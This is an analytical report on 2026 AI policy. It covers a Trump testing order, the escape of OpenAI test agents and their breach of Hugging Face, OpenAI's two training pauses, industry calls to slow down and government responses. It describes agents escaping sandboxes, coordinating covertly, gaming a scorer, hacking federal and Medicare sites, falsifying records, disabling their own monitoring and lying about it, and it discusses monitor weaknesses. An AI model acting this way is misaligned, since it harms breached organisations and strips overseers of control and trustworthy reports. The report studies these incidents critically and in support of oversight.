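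Existing agencies were also equipped to act on the evidence. Trump gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA, NIST and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, all of which had staff who understood the problem. In June he had signed a separate order to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, so responding to the December discoveries meant accelerating a plan the government already had. No agency has similar experience with loss of control. But agencies have long worked on biological weapons, and Anthropic still found its biology results a weak case, so even an agency that is ready to act seems to need fairly clear evidence.

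The third possibility is that officials acted because the measure required little of companies, and the abandoned signing is the best evidence for it. The UK institute had published its second set of tests by mid-May, so the public evidence on Mythos was much the same on 21 May, when Trump refused to sign, as on 2 June, when he signed. Between those dates, the access period shrank by two-thirds. Other terms and the politics may also have changed, but it is hard to explain Trump's reversal by anything officials had learned about the danger.

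The events of December suggest the same thing. Officials asked the public to speed up a switch that most organisations had to make anyway, and the large technology companies endorsed the request within hours. Pausing research would have been a much greater burden for Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is the one request they seem not to have met in full. The discoveries evidently alarmed officials enough to request such a demanding step, but as far as outsiders know, they did not try to compel it, and Trump has refused broader calls to slow AI development. Officials seem to have taken the danger seriously because they could see it, while the burden on companies limited what they did about it. The two episodes are too similar to show how much each factor mattered.

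### Dangers that are not about hacking

A critic can object that a government which responds mainly to security threats will neglect everything else. Biden's order defined the models of concern by three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Trump's order uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models it covers. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would not be covered. The scheme also leaves out discrimination, fake intimate images and lost jobs.

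The gap in coverage may be small for the most capable models, since a model that is good at one kind of difficult technical work is usually good at others. Mythos 5.2 came close enough to Anthropic's higher biological threshold to need a judgement call, and it would surely count as strong at hacking too. But the government would not learn what such a model can do in biology from a month spent looking for software flaws, because that takes different tests and different specialists.

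Defenders of the order can reply that the alternative was probably no order, and that once companies are used to handing over models early, officials can ask to test for other dangers. Attention to one danger need not mean neglecting another. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that allied intelligence agencies warned in June that such attacks were months rather than years away. If they are right, starting with hacking means dealing with the nearest problem first.

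The reply is persuasive about access but less persuasive about who learns from it. Security agencies have good reasons to keep secrets, and the hacking tests are classified. If the same agencies later classify their tests for other dangers, the government will know more, but the researchers, courts and voters who might press it to act will have to rely on what it chooses to tell them.

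## The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's two pauses in training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its security. In September another agent got out, and the company paused again. The Hugging Face breach had a real victim with its own logs, unlike the blackmail experiment, where critics could say that the models were completing a story. The cause was still ambiguous, and OpenAI stopped and restarted its training without settling it.

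### What the agents did

In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, and others on a research model it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off many of the usual safeguards to see how much the models could do, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another.

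Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another through a software service they shared, and then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

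OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest.

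In a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to the test. METR, which analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the automatic scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

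Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took complete control of at least one, and copied four private collections of source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets.

Press accounts differ on how long this lasted, partly because they start counting at different points. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI staff, dated the origins to 7 May and the entry into Hugging Face's servers to 9 July. OpenAI's report dates the first escape attempt it describes to 8 May and the entry to 11 July. On 9 July the agents had only broken into a program that someone was running on a different cloud service, which they then used as a base. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the campaign lasted about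 four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside its systems. Hugging Face could recover about 17,600 actions that they carried out in that time. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to METR.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

On 8 May an agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet through the shared service. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet. At about that time a team at OpenAI saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

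On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service to pass messages, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, closed the holes they knew about and let the security tests resume on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

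Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely agrees, and accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The alert of 27 June resembles the request for pictures of Columbia's wing. Stopping the test would have delayed some results, but finding out what the agents were doing was worth that delay. However, a large research operation may get many false alarms, and OpenAI has not published how many alerts it had that month. Although the decision turned out badly, outsiders can't tell without that number how unusual the warning looked at the time.

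### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the break-in with the help of its own AI tools, cut off access on 13 July and told the public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents but not to any company, because Hugging Face did not know which model was involved. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. It had also tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so it used a freely downloadable model instead.

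On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's research systems, which set off another alert on 19 July. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords after the break-in, and the companies realised that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the agents had lost access and about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents on the internet.

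### The first pause

OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August. However, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

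OpenAI had another reason for the delay besides the breach. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to the delay.

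OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new safeguards. The company isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access. It also began monitoring the written reasoning and actions of its more capable models whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If the monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, the same doubt would be a reason to stop if the monitors rated the alert as severe.

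OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used its knowledge of this attack to improve the monitors, so they would probably be worse at catching a new kind of attack.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety. The same article warned that market pressure would influence how much time they allowed, and listed several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI. A commenter in the online discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suspected the company of using safety to excuse disappointing finances. Outsiders can't easily rule this out because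 OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost.

### The wiki, the second escape and the federal websites

On 4 September, a group of researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI had known for weeks and confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had kept quiet because the case was similar to ones it had already shared. It promised rules for disclosing such incidents.

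On 20 September an agent escaped despite the new safeguards. It was taking an information-search test without internet access when it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI published a report on the escape five days later and blamed a gap in its network controls. The same day, it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites.

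In one of those incidents, agents found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The commission reported no access to non-public information, and the department reported no effect on its website or databases. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) also cites Transluce, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

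Hours after disclosing the federal incidents, OpenAI announced a second pause, which covered more than training. An OpenAI researcher said the company had stopped all internal use of its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems. OpenAI later said the pause had begun on 20 September, the day of the escape.

That suggests detection had improved. In July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them, but this time the company seems to have acted the same day. This escape was also far smaller. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that Transluce had found signs of an OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not respond to questions about it. If Transluce is right, OpenAI either missed the more serious incident that weekend or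 left it out of its report.

### The evidence for starting again

OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It first had to confirm that it had closed the gap, then run further tests in which AI agents tried to break out. It resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, and told the public on 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

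In those tests, the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

The search was worth doing, and it exposed a flaw in a widely used compression tool that affected other companies too. But it is limited evidence of safety. Finding many holes shows that the testers looked in the right places, but it also suggests that there may be more. The conclusion does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, and the agents in July had combined several difficult ones.

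Outsiders had not confirmed that the repairs worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

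### Dangerous goals, over-persistence or poor security

The most alarming explanation is that training gave the models aims, or a willingness to gain access and deceive, that they would also act on outside a test. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, then joined the attack anyway. Some abandoned their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR analysed showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts of it.

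In every case METR saw where an agent gave a reason for falsifying the record, it was trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The agents also wrote out their plans openly, which they would be unlikely to do if they were concealing a secret aim. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical", but more than 90% of the 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack quickly joined.

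OpenAI has mostly favoured over-persistence as the explanation. Its first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test (OpenAI, 2026). It also wrote that earlier models would stop when they met a barrier and return to the user, while a new one often kept looking for a way round it. The link with the unsolved tasks supports this explanation, as does OpenAI's finding that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. Training had probably made the problem worse. In one exercise, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and received a reward for doing so, and this kind of probing became more common as training continued.

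OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of its models' alignment as of its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Better security would not have changed what the agents were trying to do, but the breach can also look like ordinary carelessness about security. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to a shared service, switched off safeguards and left its reasoning monitors off for these tests. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get, it found that attacks on computer systems could become more than 100 times rarer.

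These explanations overlap, but they call for different remedies. If the problem was security, OpenAI could repair its systems and carry on with the same models. If it was over-persistence, the company would also have to remove impossible tasks and reward models for giving up, or each new model would look for ways around the repaired security. If the models had acquired dangerous aims, even those changes might not be enough, because punishing the behaviour that monitors catch could teach a model to hide it. Before training such a model further, OpenAI would need evidence about what it does when it believes nobody is watching.

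On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two recent cases that fit none of the milder explanations well. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

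The instructions were routine, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation. The false denial is harder to interpret, because models also make false statements about their own work by mistake. Whatever their cause, the cases weaken the argument for resuming training. OpenAI had accepted the risk that agents might still find a difficult way out, because it expected its monitors to notice, but these agents interfered with the monitoring.

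### What the published cases leave out

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). They may date from those months because the new safeguards worked, or because OpenAI had not yet finished reviewing later activity. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One case can affect many organisations, so this doesn't prove that there were 100 cases, but it does suggest that the published ones are only part of the total. (One incident that reached the public late was a breach of an Australian Medicare portal.)

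OpenAI's reason for leaving out the wiki incident would distort the record if the company applied it regularly. Engineers learn little about how an incident happened from a second one like it, but the second is evidence to everyone else that the problem is recurring. A regulator trying to estimate how often agents escape needs to count every incident, including repeats.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. By that standard, OpenAI eventually did quite well in the Hugging Face case. On 29 July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's brief one. But the August report gave a minute-by-minute chronology, and METR and Redwood Research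 saw the agents' unedited reasoning.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from METR's report. Those dates left out the behaviour in training from May onwards and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse. Those questions matter most for deciding whether the agents were over-persistent or had dangerous aims. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they called often unreliable and that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They also acknowledged considering that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and said this had influenced some of their editing.

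OpenAI has not explained why the team that saw agents on the internet in May did not get the tests stopped. It said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the warnings.

### Acting before the cause is known

OpenAI could pause without knowing the cause because pausing made sense under every explanation. The pause stopped agents from exploiting weak security, stopped training from rewarding more of the same behaviour, and gave staff time to investigate. Deciding when to resume was harder because it depended on the cause. In August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of its models' alignment before starting its largest run. In October, the evidence it gave for resuming was about software flaws, network restrictions, monitoring and shutdown systems, which would be sufficient only if the main problem was security.

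OpenAI has a reasonable defence for restarting training. Nobody can reliably establish what a model is aiming at, so a company that waited for a full explanation might never restart. A model that isn't running also produces no new evidence about how it behaves, and strong containment lets researchers study a model whose motives they don't understand. But this argument supports running small experiments first, and it requires containment good enough to justify the company's confidence in it, which someone outside the company would have to check.

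The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has mentioned "great cost" and delays to its research but hasn't given a figure. The monitoring may cost more than the investigation, because it requires about 20% as much computing as whatever it monitors. At that rate, monitoring $75 million worth of computing costs $15 million, and the expense continues as long as the monitors run.

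In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed its most advanced AI over an imminent safety concern. OpenAI paused training twice in three months, but it did so after its agents had escaped, stopped for only a few weeks each time, and decided when to resume. The players had to consider giving up the race because of harm that had not yet happened, a choice OpenAI has not faced. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

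## The calls to slow AI development and how governments answered

OpenAI made both of its decisions to pause on its own. Between the two pauses, in the second week of September 2026, people at the leading AI companies began calling for the whole industry to slow down, and within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had expressed some support. By early December the United States had a voluntary accord, a channel to Beijing for reporting AI incidents, and several draft laws, but none of these required any company to slow down.

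### The warnings from inside Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of focusing on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He also called on other staff to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. His post on X got more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that the post lacked any guidance on what people should do.

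Most of the evidence Coxon cited was already public. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he mentioned models that can detect when they are being tested, and the summer's break-ins by AI agents. He added testimony about his colleagues, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two senior researchers still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced models,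 added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

This is good evidence of what some insiders believe. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic to leave, and Hubinger and Marks spoke against the usual interest of an employer about to sell stock to the public. It is much weaker evidence of the danger itself. Hubinger offered his figure as a personal view, without a calculation, and a 10% forecast could be exactly right and humanity would still survive nine times out of ten. He judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Axios conceded that nobody could validate such vague warnings, but argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Their early access is a reason to ask them what they have seen. Cal Newport, who criticized the whole episode, recalled a former OpenAI engineer who in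 2023 was sure the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more specific warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, both because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because of the Hugging Face breach. He accepted that the breach had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but thought that more capable agents with the same aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

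He proposed three steps:

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the access of employees, who check safety practices and training and report incidents | Each company | To do it now |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, with government help where the law stands in the way | Nothing |
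| Coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it | Governments | Nothing |

Amodei argued that a delay of even a year or two would now let researchers greatly reduce the risk, though he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

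Amodei's forecast is easier to check than Hubinger's because it has a date, but it is only about what a swarm *could* do. If nobody has hijacked the internet by September 2027, he can still say that a swarm was able to. The weaker part of his argument is the inference from the July breach to a future one. The July agents got as far as they did partly because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and given them tasks that may have been impossible. More capable agents would be more dangerous under those conditions, but the forecast also depends on someone repeating the conditions, or on agents that don't need them. Amodei responds that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

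Amodei's rivals agreed with him about different things. Sam Altman endorsed pacing and said OpenAI would also take in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, but he named no policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

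None of them offered new evidence, and none promised to slow down alone. The only commitment Anthropic and OpenAI made at once was to let evaluators in, which would help check a slowdown but doesn't itself slow development. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, the companies should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Anthropic had already answered this argument in February, when it dropped its promise to pause and said that if one company stops alone, the least careful companies set the pace. Both arguments have force. OpenAI did stop alone twice and survived, but those pauses lasted weeks, while Amodei has in mind a year or two.

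### From "hoax" to "morally binding"

President Trump answered the next day, during a golf tournament in Ireland. He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax". He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*).

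Fifteen days later Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence". The companies agreed on four layers of control: internal checks on what their models can do and whether they hack into systems they shouldn't, a team to see that those checks work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

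NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and that the signatories left open who would choose the auditors and what standard the auditors would apply. They also did not settle what should happen if an auditor finds that the controls don't work. The accord is a process rule of the kind Casper and colleagues favour, except that developers have no legal duty to follow it. Still, it changed the administration's position. According to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, officials had distrusted the outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, and Sacks had dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience". In early December a White House body set 31 December as the deadline for developers to hire their auditors.

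Eastland attributes the change to the approaching elections, and cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who wanted stricter controls on AI. New evidence is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI disclosed another escape and the incidents on federal websites between 14 and 29 September, but nothing that became public in that period made extinction look much more likely.

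### What Trump and Xi agreed

The Chinese reaction to Amodei was as suspicious as Trump's. Alberto quotes Global Times, a state newspaper, describing his essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global rule-making. Before Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Yet during the visit the two leaders agreed to begin a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

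The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel in November as a direct way to alert the other side to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision AI makes. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

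The incident channel is the most useful of these. Players in all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted one. But governments can only pass on what they know, and a company may take a long time to tell them about an incident, as happened with the Medicare breach described below.

In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. The rule is binding on companies, and it helps the United States compete with China. Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). After the meeting, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not to regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd,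 2026, *Bessent*).

### Congress

Within days of the essay, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress. At a hearing on rogue agents at the end of the month, Hawley proposed making companies liable for the agents' attacks (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), but no vote followed.

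In the November elections the Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) correctly treats this as a sign of pressure for AI legislation, but the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills. A September AP-NORC poll asked about AI alone and found that 64% of Americans thought it was developing too fast.

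By 4 December there were three serious proposals, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for testing advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft, both parties) | Government staff inside the companies | The regulator could cap how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for what their models do to others |
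| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Of these measures, only the SAFE AI Act would give a government the power Amodei asked for, to limit AI progress itself. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months is right, the danger would come before those provisions took effect. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers had not agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws like SB 53, and Trump can veto whatever they pass.

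### Europe and Australia

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could fine them from August 2026. In November 2025, well before the September warnings, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Opponents of early regulation can fairly say that the law arrived before anyone knew how to comply with it. But the proposal did not postpone the duties on the most capable models, which are the ones relevant to Amodei's warning.

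In 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but in December 2025 it decided to rely mainly on existing law. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

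A breach with minor effects therefore changed the direction of policy in a country that had just decided against new rules. The delay in reporting it probably mattered more than the damage. A minister who hears of a break-in three months late has good reason to object, whatever the agent was trying to do. The obvious remedy is to make companies report break-ins quickly, and governments can do that without settling how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

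Here is how much of all this bound anyone:

| Government | Statements and voluntary steps, September to early December | Binding on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Accord on audits; three proposals and a proposed ban in Congress | No new federal safety law; tighter chip controls aimed at China |
| United States and China | Incident channel, dialogue, understanding on military AI | Nothing |
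| European Union | Reconsideration of the rules for high-risk uses | Duties on the most capable models, from before the warnings |
| Australia | Condemnation of the Medicare breach; plans for tougher rules | Nothing new by November |

### The lawsuit

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

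The groups are using testimony that was too vague for a regulator to use as evidence against the people who gave it. Courts generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements, and AI leaders have made many about the risks. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". But warning that AI may end in disaster does not show that building it is unlawful, and the leaders will reply that they build it because others would do so less carefully. The groups also have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which California has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. The state's supreme court has since accepted staff time spent fighting an unfair practice as such a loss.

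Even if the suit fails, it discourages honesty, because a lawyer who reads it will advise people like Hubinger not to post a number. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar point about Anthropic's old policy. A law protecting employees who speak about risk would not help chief executives.

### Whether a visible incident opens the way

People who work on AI policy have long expected that a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe, might persuade governments to act when arguments had not. The idea has a basis in political science. John Kingdon argued in 1984 that laws pass when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, and that a crisis can briefly bring them together. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), compared several kinds of disaster and found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to put prevention on the agenda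 in Congress, largely because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and had proposals ready.

The opposite view is that no such moment will come for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave the building, and that no event will do this for AI because each one will have an innocent explanation. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two people who had been told to ignore it. A related worry is that people will stop reacting after enough incidents end harmlessly, as NASA did with foam. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects something like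 this with military AI. VOA quotes him as saying that fatal mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

History supports each side in different circumstances.

| Event | How it looked at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A medicine sold as Elixir Sulfanilamide kills more than 100 Americans (1937) | One product, one poison | Congress passed a drug-safety law in 1938, after five years of debate |
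| Cuban missile crisis (1962) | A narrow escape that both sides recognised | A hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year |
| Swine flu at a US army base (1976) | Perhaps a new pandemic | The government vaccinated more than 40 million people; no pandemic came |
| A stuck valve at the Davis-Besse reactor (1977) | A malfunction without damage | No effective warning to other operators |
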